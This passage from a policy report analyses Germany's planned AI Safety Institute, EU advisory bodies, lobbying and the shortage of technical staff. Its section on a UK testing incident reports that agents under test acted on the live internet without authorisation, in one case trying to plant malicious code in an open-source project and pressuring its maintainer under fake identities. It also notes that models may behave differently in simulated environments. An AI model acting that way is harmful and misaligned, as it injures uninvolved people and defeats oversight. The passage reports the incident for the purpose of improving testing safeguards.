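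The first phase weakens this advantage because both authorities behind the institute have their own enforcement powers. Pralle and colleagues describe how confidential information could be used in an enforcement case. BNetzA can ask the Commission to use its powers over a general-purpose model if BNetzA needs this to supervise AI systems. A developer might fear that BNetzA would base such a request on information the developer had voluntarily given DE-AISI.

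Pralle and colleagues suggest that DE-AISI should share only general findings with the two authorities, and nothing about individual developers that a regulator could use. This would be simple for a separate institute, but it is much harder while DE-AISI's staff work for those same authorities. The BSI has said that DE-AISI will not regulate or supervise the market, but that statement does not specify what a BNetzA employee may tell a colleague.

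Voluntary access makes an institute dependent on the companies. Wählisch points out that an institute that criticises a developer too harshly may lose access to its next model. Companies can also mention government tests in their own reports without disclosing the findings or their own response to them.

Access may depend on foreign governments too. In June, Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt commented on the US government's decision to block access to Anthropic models that were good at finding software vulnerabilities. According to DPA's *Minister* (2026), he warned that countries with no part in shaping the technology could "very quickly" find themselves "among the victims". DE-AISI can test publicly downloadable models without permission from a company or a government, but the models it most needs to see are unreleased.

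### What happens after a dangerous finding

Suppose DE-AISI tests a new version of the model from Company A, the fictional developer used earlier as an example. The testers discover that the model can shut down a water utility's control system without human help. Several bodies could do something about it:

| Who could learn of the finding | What they could do | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
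| Company A | Improve the safeguards or delay the release | Whether it has to respond |
| Federal government | Prepare for attacks and talk to the company | Which findings go to the National Security Council, and how quickly |
| BSI | Warn utilities and help them protect their systems | How much it may reveal about the model |
| AI Office | Demand information, evaluate the model and order safeguards | Whether and when DE-AISI must inform it |
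| BNetzA | Act against AI systems under its supervision, or ask the Commission to act against the model | Whether it may use confidential findings |
| The public | Take precautions and demand action | When DE-AISI may or must publish |

The AI Office has the strongest powers over the model if Company A has placed it on the EU market, but DE-AISI lacks a connection to the AI Office. Wählisch warns that without a formal process for acting on its evaluations, the institute could produce impressive research that has no effect.

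Requiring the institute to report every dangerous finding to the AI Office would close this gap, but the institute could then lose its access to models. Company A would have little reason to volunteer a model if each bad result went straight to its supervisor. Letting the institute decide what to report would preserve trust, but it might then stay silent to protect its relationship with the company.

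As a compromise, Company A and DE-AISI could agree on the conditions before testing begins. Company A could get a fixed period to repair ordinary weaknesses, while DE-AISI would immediately report any ability that threatened lives or critical infrastructure. Company A would know the consequences in advance, and the institute could not later be talked out of reporting.

For some models, DE-AISI may have no authority to report to. If Company A has not yet released its model, it could argue that the AI Act's exclusion for research and testing applies. A specialised model that designs viruses might not count as a general-purpose model, and then the rules on systemic risk would not cover it, however dangerous it was. The German government could still negotiate with the developer or propose a new law, but DE-AISI's finding would not trigger any of the AI Office's existing powers over systemic-risk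 models.

Wählisch proposes judging the institute by what others do with its findings. The institute could count how often an evaluation led a company to change a model, helped an authority prevent an incident or improved the defences of critical infrastructure. Where details must stay secret, it could publish totals and anonymised cases. These figures would be more informative than the number of reports, although a company may have planned to change its model anyway.

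### Frontier security or a broader remit

Bitkom wants the institute to study only the most advanced models and their effects on Germany's national security and sovereignty. The subjects it proposes are offensive cyber capabilities, misuse for weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. These closely match the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice must assess. Bitkom thinks the institute should leave employment, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the bodies that already deal with them.

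Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want a broader remit, which according to Wählisch would include privacy, ethics and human oversight, as well as the use of AI in employment, healthcare, public services and law enforcement. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* presents a concept by three DFKI researchers and four colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and the CISPA research centre for information security. Kevin Baum, one of the seven, describes the institute as "a roof with interfaces" to standards bodies, developers, industry, science and authorities. He wants to avoid adding another centre to a fragmented field.

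The case for Bitkom's proposal is that other German authorities can examine a CV-sorting program, but hardly any can test whether a model helps to build a biological weapon. A small institute could easily spend all its time on the more common problems. A narrow remit also reassures developers, who may hesitate to share a model with an institute that could later move into areas close to regulation. Bitkom has an interest in a narrow remit, since its members include many of the companies that would face more scrutiny under a broader one.

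The DFKI researchers' proposal addresses a different weakness: the authorities that supervise AI in offices and hospitals also need technical expertise, and BNetzA's competence centre was to have only four people for its coordinating work. But DE-AISI could develop test methods for those authorities without taking over their cases. The government seems to be moving towards a broader institute in the second phase, but has not said how broad.

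Pralle and colleagues argue that DE-AISI should cover more than the AI Act's systemic-risk models. It should also consider specialised models, such as those trained on genomes, which could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They also warn that a very wide definition of "frontier AI" would overstretch the institute. Selecting specialised models by the severity of the harm they could cause would keep the number manageable.

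### Company or public authority

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wants world-class experts for the institute, and AI developers want the same people. Pralle and colleagues cite an industry report by the payroll platform Rise, which found that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists had risen 45 per cent since 2023.

Two sets of rules limit the salaries the institute could offer. A federal authority pays its employees according to the public-sector collective agreement. The *Besserstellungsverbot* prevents organisations that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Turning the institute into a company would loosen the first restriction, but the *Besserstellungsverbot* would still apply.

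Bitkom therefore asks for both a federally owned limited company (GmbH) and a law that exempts the company from the pay rule. The model is SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk innovation, which is a GmbH owned entirely by the federal government. A 2023 law lets SPRIND pay more where there are compelling reasons, without waiting for a ministry's approval.

The same law lets SPRIND carry 30 per cent of its yearly federal funding into later years. An institute with a budget of €75 million could keep up to €22.5 million for the following year under this rule. If a developer postponed a model from December to February, the testers could keep the money they had set aside for computing power.

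A conventional authority would fit more easily into the existing administration, and a GmbH has no automatic advantage without the accompanying law. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether an institute under public law could get similar freedoms. That seems possible, since the British institute is part of a ministry and still pays more than the rest of the civil service. The legal form therefore matters less than the exemptions that come with it.

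A GmbH would also be subject to political influence, because the federal government, as its only shareholder, would appoint the director and could issue instructions. Wählisch cites the United States, where the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and gave more weight to national security and competitiveness. To protect DE-AISI from such changes, he recommends stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. The German government could write both into the institute's founding law, whichever legal form it chooses.

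Proposed annual budgets range from €60 million to at least €75 million. Bitkom asks for at least €100 million over the first two years and €75 million a year after that, but would release the money only as the institute recruits leading experts. This condition would prevent the government from paying for an institute that cannot do the work. It could also slow recruitment, because leading researchers may not want to join before the money is secure.

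### The British and French institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is the main model in the German debate. It was founded in 2023 and recruited researchers from leading AI companies within its first eleven weeks. The prime minister at the time personally helped recruit the first of them. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) instead brings together existing organisations.

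| | DE-AISI | UK AI Security Institute | INESIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Joint core at two authorities, under two ministries | Part of the ministry for science and technology | Four existing organisations, with no separate legal entity |
| Yearly budget | Not published | £66 million | Presumably part of its members' budgets |
| Staff | Not published | More than 250 | Presumably its members' employees |

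At the exchange rate Bitkom used, the British budget is about €76 million, or roughly €300,000 per employee, which has to cover salaries, research and other costs. The British institute also has priority access to government computing power, so the same budget would buy less in Germany if DE-AISI had to rent its own chips.

The British institute has tested Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before their release, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. Bitkom attributes this access to the institute's research, which has appeared at leading AI conferences and in the journal *Science*. On this account, developers cooperate because they learn from the tests. That would be hard for a new institute to copy, since it needs access to models to build the reputation that earns such access. Even the British institute's access is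 not secure, and Pralle and colleagues cite recent reporting on it as a sign that getting models before release can be difficult.

DE-AISI currently resembles INESIA more than the British institute. Pooling existing organisations is quick and avoids setting up another body. INESIA's members also already have expertise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. But each organisation keeps its own priorities and pay scales. INESIA may also face the same problem with confidential information as Germany if a member has powers over the companies whose models it tests.

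### The UK testing incident

A well-funded institute can still make serious mistakes. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. This appears to be the incident with Claude Mythos 5 that the institute reported in August. Wählisch writes that in the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

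The institute had not actively monitored the agent. Its own staff later discovered the behaviour, and the institute disclosed it and set out to change its testing practices. The disclosure allowed other testers to learn from the mistake, but the people affected had never agreed to take part in an experiment.

The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default, which makes its tests less realistic. Testers can simulate the internet, but this takes work, and a capable model may notice the difference and behave more carefully. Where live access is necessary, someone has to watch the agent while it works and be able to stop it at once, because reading the logs the next day would be too late to prevent it from contacting a stranger.

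Testers also have to confirm that a supposedly closed environment is actually closed, unlike those in the separate incidents that Anthropic disclosed. An institute could check this by trying to reach an outside server from inside the test environment before starting the model.

Wählisch recommends that DE-AISI adopt strict controls on outside access, continuous monitoring, clear limits on what agents may do and independent review of serious incidents. Independent review is especially important in Germany's first phase. If an agent tested by the BSI attacked a German company, the BSI would have caused the incident and also be responsible for the country's cybersecurity, so someone else would have to investigate.

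## How researchers and advisers shape regulation

Several think tanks, an industry association and groups of researchers proposed a remit, a budget or a legal form for DE-AISI, but none of them had a vote on it. Other outside experts have more formal influence. The chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's safety chapter decided what went into the text, and the AI Office has to consider alerts from the Scientific Panel. An adviser's recommendations are usually easy to find, but it is much harder to tell whether they changed a rule.

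### The main roles

| Role | What the person produces | Who receives it | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff in an authority | Test results, assessments of companies' documents | Colleagues who decide on orders and fines | The authority can act on the findings |
| Scientific Panel member | Opinions, alerts, questions for providers | AI Office, national authorities | The AI Office must consider an alert but can close it |
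| Advisory Forum member | Opinions and recommendations | Commission, AI Board | Advice only |
| Standards delegate | Draft text and comments | Standards committee | The text can become part of a harmonised standard |
| Author of a commissioned study | Report or checklist | The authority that ordered it | None, unless the authority adopts it |
| Parliamentary expert | Written statements, answers at hearings | Members of parliament | No vote on laws |
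| Think-tank adviser | Articles, briefings, proposed wording | Ministries, members of parliament, the press | None |

Technical staff influence regulation most directly, although outsiders rarely see it. Many teams at the BSI work on AI, including systems that recognise traffic signs, and the agency contributes to standards at bodies such as DIN. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe what can happen when such staff do not understand a technology. Engineers at the US aviation authority did not fully understand the risks of the flight-control software later implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. The software was wrongly classed as low-risk and so escaped closer scrutiny.

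A standards delegate can also have a lasting effect. A German convenor helped produce EN 18286, which now gives companies a presumption of conformity. By contrast, the European Commission's October 2026 study on responsibility for systemic risk is not binding.

Some researchers advise through standing groups. The Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat (2025), which advises Germany's National Cyber Security Council, wrote a paper on generative AI for policymakers. Some of the paper's recommendations could help put the AI Act's requirements into practice. The Bundestag's study commission on AI brought together 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts between 2018 and 2020. The experts could vote on the commission's report but not on any law.

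### The Scientific Panel

The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 for two years, after a public call. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) reserves at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. The Commission's list of members includes 49 nationals of these countries, one more than the minimum.

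Germany has the maximum of three members: Judith Simon, Mario Fritz and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. Other members work in Germany. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin come from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and the legal scholar Michèle Finck, a national of Luxembourg, works in Tübingen, according to the University of Tübingen's *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026). The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

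Members may not work for an AI provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish a declaration of interests that includes relevant circumstances of close family members, and update it when something changes. The AI Act forbids them to take instructions from anyone (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the independence rules.

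These rules are hard to apply to panel members whose organisations test unreleased models. Such testing usually requires an agreement with the model's developer, so the Commission has to judge whether that agreement could influence the panel member. The rules also don't exclude people who used to work for a developer, such as Miles Brundage, who was at OpenAI until 2024.

Another issue is that some panel members are close to the regulator. Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung helped to lead the drafting of the Code, and may have to advise on whether their own text works. Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, is also a member. Their knowledge is useful, but the panel is also supposed to alert the AI Office to risks that the office has missed.

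The panel can act on its own initiative, but it depends on the AI Office for information and enforcement:

- To request information from a provider, the member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 people. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate.
- To issue a qualified alert about a systemic risk, the panel needs a majority of its members, or 31 people. The AI Office then decides whether to take action or close the alert.

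The office has two weeks to make each decision once it has a complete request or alert. If it obtains the information, only the member leading the task and the appointed contributors can see it. The other members may therefore have to vote on an alert without seeing the evidence behind it.

The pay rules also favour work that the AI Office requests, because members receive a fee for it but the regulation provides none for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. A member with a full-time university job would have to investigate a suspected danger in their spare time and then persuade 30 colleagues.

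The panel has already had some influence. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, self-improving AI, and whether people can still monitor new models. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This is unusually good evidence of influence because the body that received the advice confirmed using it. The Commission did not disclose which questions came from the panel, so it is unclear how much the panel changed the requests.

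### The Advisory Forum

The Advisory Forum is larger and represents interests as well as expertise. The European Commission selected 174 members from more than 700 applications. Five bodies have permanent seats: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and the three European standardisation organisations.

Robert Kilian, one of the German members, represents the AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) and its more than 650 member companies. He sits on the association's board and is chief legal officer of the AI company Noxtua. Kristof Meding represents a research institute for AI and law in Tübingen. Forum members, unlike members of the Scientific Panel, may work for companies that the AI Act regulates.

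The Forum writes opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them. The Commission must also consult it when preparing requests for standards or drafting common specifications, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). The Commission doesn't have to follow the advice. The Forum publishes a yearly report on its activities.

The AI Act requires its Advisory Forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 non-profit organisations among the 174 members, or about a fifth. ECNL is itself a non-profit that defends civil society, and one of its staff sits on the Forum. Its count may understate the non-commercial side, since public universities are not necessarily registered as non-profits. But if companies and their associations hold most of the seats, voting rules could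 matter as much as the quality of the arguments.

The Forum also started late. The selection ended nine months after applications closed, so the members had no formal say on the AI Omnibus. In a letter published by Statewatch, civil society groups and academics said that delays are especially hard on organisations with uncertain funding, which have to plan staffing in advance. In November 2026 the Forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, Uuk reports. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata commercial ones.

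### KIRA's campaign for a German institute

The Berlin think tank KIRA called for a German AI institute almost 15 months before the government decided to found one. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, Fox and Leicht (2025) warned against relying on foreign institutes and said these would need a German counterpart with enough expertise to understand their findings.

They proposed three tasks for the institute: spotting new AI trends early, advising the government on AI and national security, and researching AI-enabled threats. The institute would be a federally owned company, separate from BNetzA. For its budget, they cited the roughly €60 million a year that the United Kingdom planned to spend on its own institute.

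The article appeared on 17 March 2025, three weeks after the federal election. According to its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, KIRA sent it that day to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and the ministries then responsible for digital affairs and the economy. The timing was good because the parties were negotiating the next government's programme. But the digital ministry, which later helped set up DE-AISI, did not exist yet, and the interior ministry was not a listed recipient.

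The campaign was small. In 2025 KIRA spent between €110,001 and €120,000 on all its advocacy, which also included a 31-page study on expanding Germany's AI computing capacity. The equivalent of 2.25 full-time employees did this work. Its donations came to between €170,001 and €180,000, and the register names three large donors:

| Donor | Amount in 2025 |
|---|---|
| GTR Foundation | €110,001 to €120,000 |
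| Reinhard Wiesemann | €30,001 to €40,000 |
| Mercator Stiftung | €10,001 to €20,000 |

By December 2025, KIRA had made its proposal more specific. The Lobbyregister (2025) entry from that month also asks for an exemption from the rule that limits pay at federally funded organisations, and for eventual access to classified documents. The government has followed only some of the recommendations:

| KIRA's recommendation | Situation in early December 2026 |
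|---|---|
| Found an institute | Done |
| Give it no regulatory powers | Done |
| Keep it separate from BNetzA | Not in the first phase |
| Limit it to national security | Wider remit planned |
| Make it a federally owned company | Undecided |
| Exempt it from the pay rule | No public decision |
| Fund it at about the British level | No published budget |

### Sequence and cause

KIRA asked for an institute and the government later founded one, but KIRA was not alone in pushing for it. German AI researchers had published an open letter before KIRA's article appeared, and Bitkom also campaigned for an institute. Britain and France already had institutes, and Pralle and colleagues describe the German decision as implementing a promise the country made in Seoul in 2024. The debate over Claude Mythos in spring 2026 made the subject urgent.

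The timing suggests that Mythos mattered more than any single paper. A year after KIRA's article, the government had still not decided to found an institute, but it did so within months of Anthropic's warning. The content of the decision also suggests this, since the government adopted the ideas that had broad support and left the more specific ones open. Die Zeit reported that the institute would also examine laws for use in a crisis, which was not among KIRA's three tasks.

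KIRA may still have contributed. When a crisis makes ministers want an institute quickly, officials look for existing proposals, and KIRA's had been in the Chancellery for a year. Its arguments could also have reached the government through others, since Bitkom later asked for the same legal form and exemption from the pay rule. Internal drafts or interviews with the officials could show whether this happened. Without them, it is fair to conclude that KIRA helped prepare a decision that Germany might well have taken anyway.

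It is also hard to tell whether KIRA's earlier work influenced the AI Act. The final law contains the binding duties on developers that KIRA wanted, but Parliament had supported them since June 2023. KIRA first appeared in the lobby register in January 2024, after the negotiators had reached their deal, so the register has no KIRA entry from the decisive months. The clearest link between KIRA and the rules is its managing director, Daniel Privitera, who helped write the Code's safety chapter as a vice-chair.

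Political scientists have tried to measure influence by comparing what interest groups wanted with what they got. *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) does this for 70 EU proposals and finds that business groups were less successful than citizen groups, partly because businesses were often defending existing rules against change. A group also counts as successful if legislators already agreed with it, so this method measures success rather than influence. The study also covers legislation, whereas much of the AI Act's detail comes from standards, codes and guidelines, which attract less public attention.

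### What makes technical advice usable

A single technical fact can change a policymaker's view. *Techies Wanted*, a guide for people with technical backgrounds, describes an influential policymaker who did not know that adapting an existing model takes only a small fraction of the compute needed to train it. After learning this, the policymaker came to favour restrictions on publishing some models. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates how advisers can influence policy with a simple fact that bears directly on a decision the policymaker has to make.

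Most findings need more preparation before officials can use them. An official has to know which legal duty a proposal would make more specific, how to test compliance, what it would cost and when there will be a chance to adopt it. The official also has to know how certain the finding is, because companies will attack its weakest point. A clear link to a legal duty helped the AI Office's workshop on outside evaluators. The Code already required evaluators to be qualified and independent, so the experts could concentrate on defining those terms. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results.

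Suppose a researcher wants to turn the finding about cheap adaptation into a rule. Since such adaptation, called fine-tuning, can remove a model's refusals, tests of the original model can understate the danger of publishing it. A new measure in the Code could read:

> Before publishing a model's parameters, the signatory shall fine-tune a copy to comply with harmful requests, using at least 0.1 per cent of the original training compute. It shall repeat its evaluations on this copy and base its risk assessment on the higher score.

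| What an official needs | What the researcher can offer |
|---|---|
| Legal link | Article 55 requires adversarial testing, and the Code requires safeguards that suit the way a company releases a model |
| Measurable test | A minimum amount of fine-tuning, followed by evaluations the company already runs |
| Cost | For the earlier example of a model with 400 billion parameters, about 20,000 chip-hours, or €50,000 at an assumed €2.50 an hour, plus the repeated evaluations |
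| Timing | The next review of the Code, possibly in 2027 |
| Level of certainty | High that fine-tuning can remove refusals; low that 0.1 per cent is the right amount |

The draft is easy to check, but it leaves out part of the finding. Research shows that fine-tuning is cheap, but it does not show that fine-tuning becomes dangerous at 0.1 per cent. Putting a number on a general observation makes the limit look more scientific than it is. The number also draws attention to compute, although an attacker with a few hundred well-chosen examples may achieve more than one with a large budget and poor data.

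A company could meet the compute requirement by fine-tuning on examples that hardly change the model. The drafters could close this loophole by also requiring the fine-tuning to match the skill of a realistic attacker, but the company and the AI Office could then disagree about what "realistic" means. The rule would also not cover people who alter the parameters directly, without further training.

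A wrong number would do less harm if the AI Office could update it every year. The drafters could also record the evidence and its limits in the Code's recitals, so that nobody later mistakes the 0.1 per cent figure for an established threshold.

### The shortage of technical staff

Reuel, Soder and colleagues argue that governments lack the people to write such rules and check whether companies follow them. They cite US data from 2017 showing that less than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs went into government, while more than 65 per cent joined companies and over a quarter stayed in universities. These figures are old and cover only the US, but the researchers report similar concerns in Germany and the UK.

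Pay is one reason authorities struggle to hire technical experts. The government's cost estimate for the KI-MIG implies labour costs of about €105,000 a year for each extra post at BaFin. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that amount. Higher salaries would help most in recruiting the few specialists who can test frontier models. An authority also needs people who can read technical documentation or check a company's statistics, and it can train some of them itself.

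The Commission can normally hire only EU citizens, which rules out many experts from Britain and the United States. The Scientific Panel partly makes up for this, because 11 of its members come from outside the EU and its closest partner countries. But panel members have other jobs and cannot replace permanent staff who follow a model from its first notification to a possible fine.

Universities could contribute more if they rewarded academics for policy work. An academic who spends six months on a standard or a government report may publish less and wait longer for a permanent post. Reuel, Soder and colleagues suggest fellowships that place researchers in government, funding for interdisciplinary research, and legal protection for people who audit AI systems.

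Authorities can also leave some of the work to standards bodies and private auditors. But qualified auditors are scarce too, and standards bodies depend heavily on experts from the industry that will have to follow the standards. That dependence matters little when everyone wants the same result, such as plugs that fit, but when a stricter test would cost companies money, their experts have a reason to argue for a weaker one.

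### Donors, companies and changes of job

KIRA depends heavily on one donor, the GTR Foundation, which provided between 61 and 71 per cent of the donations KIRA received in 2025. If the foundation stopped giving, KIRA would have to cut much of its work, so its staff could hesitate to take positions the foundation dislikes. There is no public evidence that they have done so, and none of the named donors is an AI developer.

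Companies can use more channels at once. A large developer can employ its own lobbyists, join an association such as Bitkom, send engineers to standards committees and seek a seat on the Advisory Forum. Governments also invite executives to advise them directly. The co-chairs of Germany's Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, an expert commission on competition and AI, include executives from Schwarz Digits and Sage AI Labs as well as a law professor. These executives know the market well, but their companies could gain from the commission's recommendations.

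Disclosure rules in Berlin and Brussels reveal different parts of this activity:

| | Germany's lobby register | EU Transparency Register |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Spending on advocacy | Lobbying costs for commercial interests; total budget for non-commercial groups |
| Large donors | Names those who give over €10,000 and more than 10 per cent of all donations | Names those who give non-commercial groups over €10,000 and more than 10 per cent of the budget |
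| Documents | Important written statements and their recipients | No general duty to publish them |
| Meetings | No list of individual meetings | Commissioners and senior Commission staff publish their meetings with lobbyists separately |
| Main sanction | Fine of up to €50,000 | Removal from the register and loss of access |

In Berlin, anyone can read KIRA's article and see which ministries received it, but not whether an official discussed it with its authors. In Brussels, the public can often see that a company met with officials, but the listed topic may be as broad as "AI policy", which gives little idea of what the company asked for. Influence would be easier to trace if both places disclosed documents as well as meetings.

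Since June 2024, German federal ministries have had to state in the explanation of a bill whether lobbyists contributed substantially to its content. The rule did not apply to DE-AISI, because the National Security Council founded it without a bill. If the government later drafts a law for the institute, the responsible ministry would have to state whether proposals such as KIRA's or Bitkom's had substantially shaped the text.

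Job changes are harder to regulate. For two years after leaving, EU officials must inform their institution before taking a new job, and senior officials normally may not lobby their former colleagues in the first year. For 18 months after leaving office, German ministers must report any new job outside public service, and the government can delay the move. The Scientific Panel's rules contain no waiting period, so a member could advise on an investigation of a developer and join that developer after their term ends, though the duty of confidentiality would still apply.

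A long waiting period would reduce this risk but could worsen the staff shortage, because few specialists would join an authority for three years if they then had to spend two more outside their field. A narrower rule would deter fewer of them. Former staff could return to industry at once, but they would have to stay out of cases they had worked on and could not contact their former authority on their new employer's behalf. The AI Office could apply the same rule to panel members who had seen a company's confidential documents.
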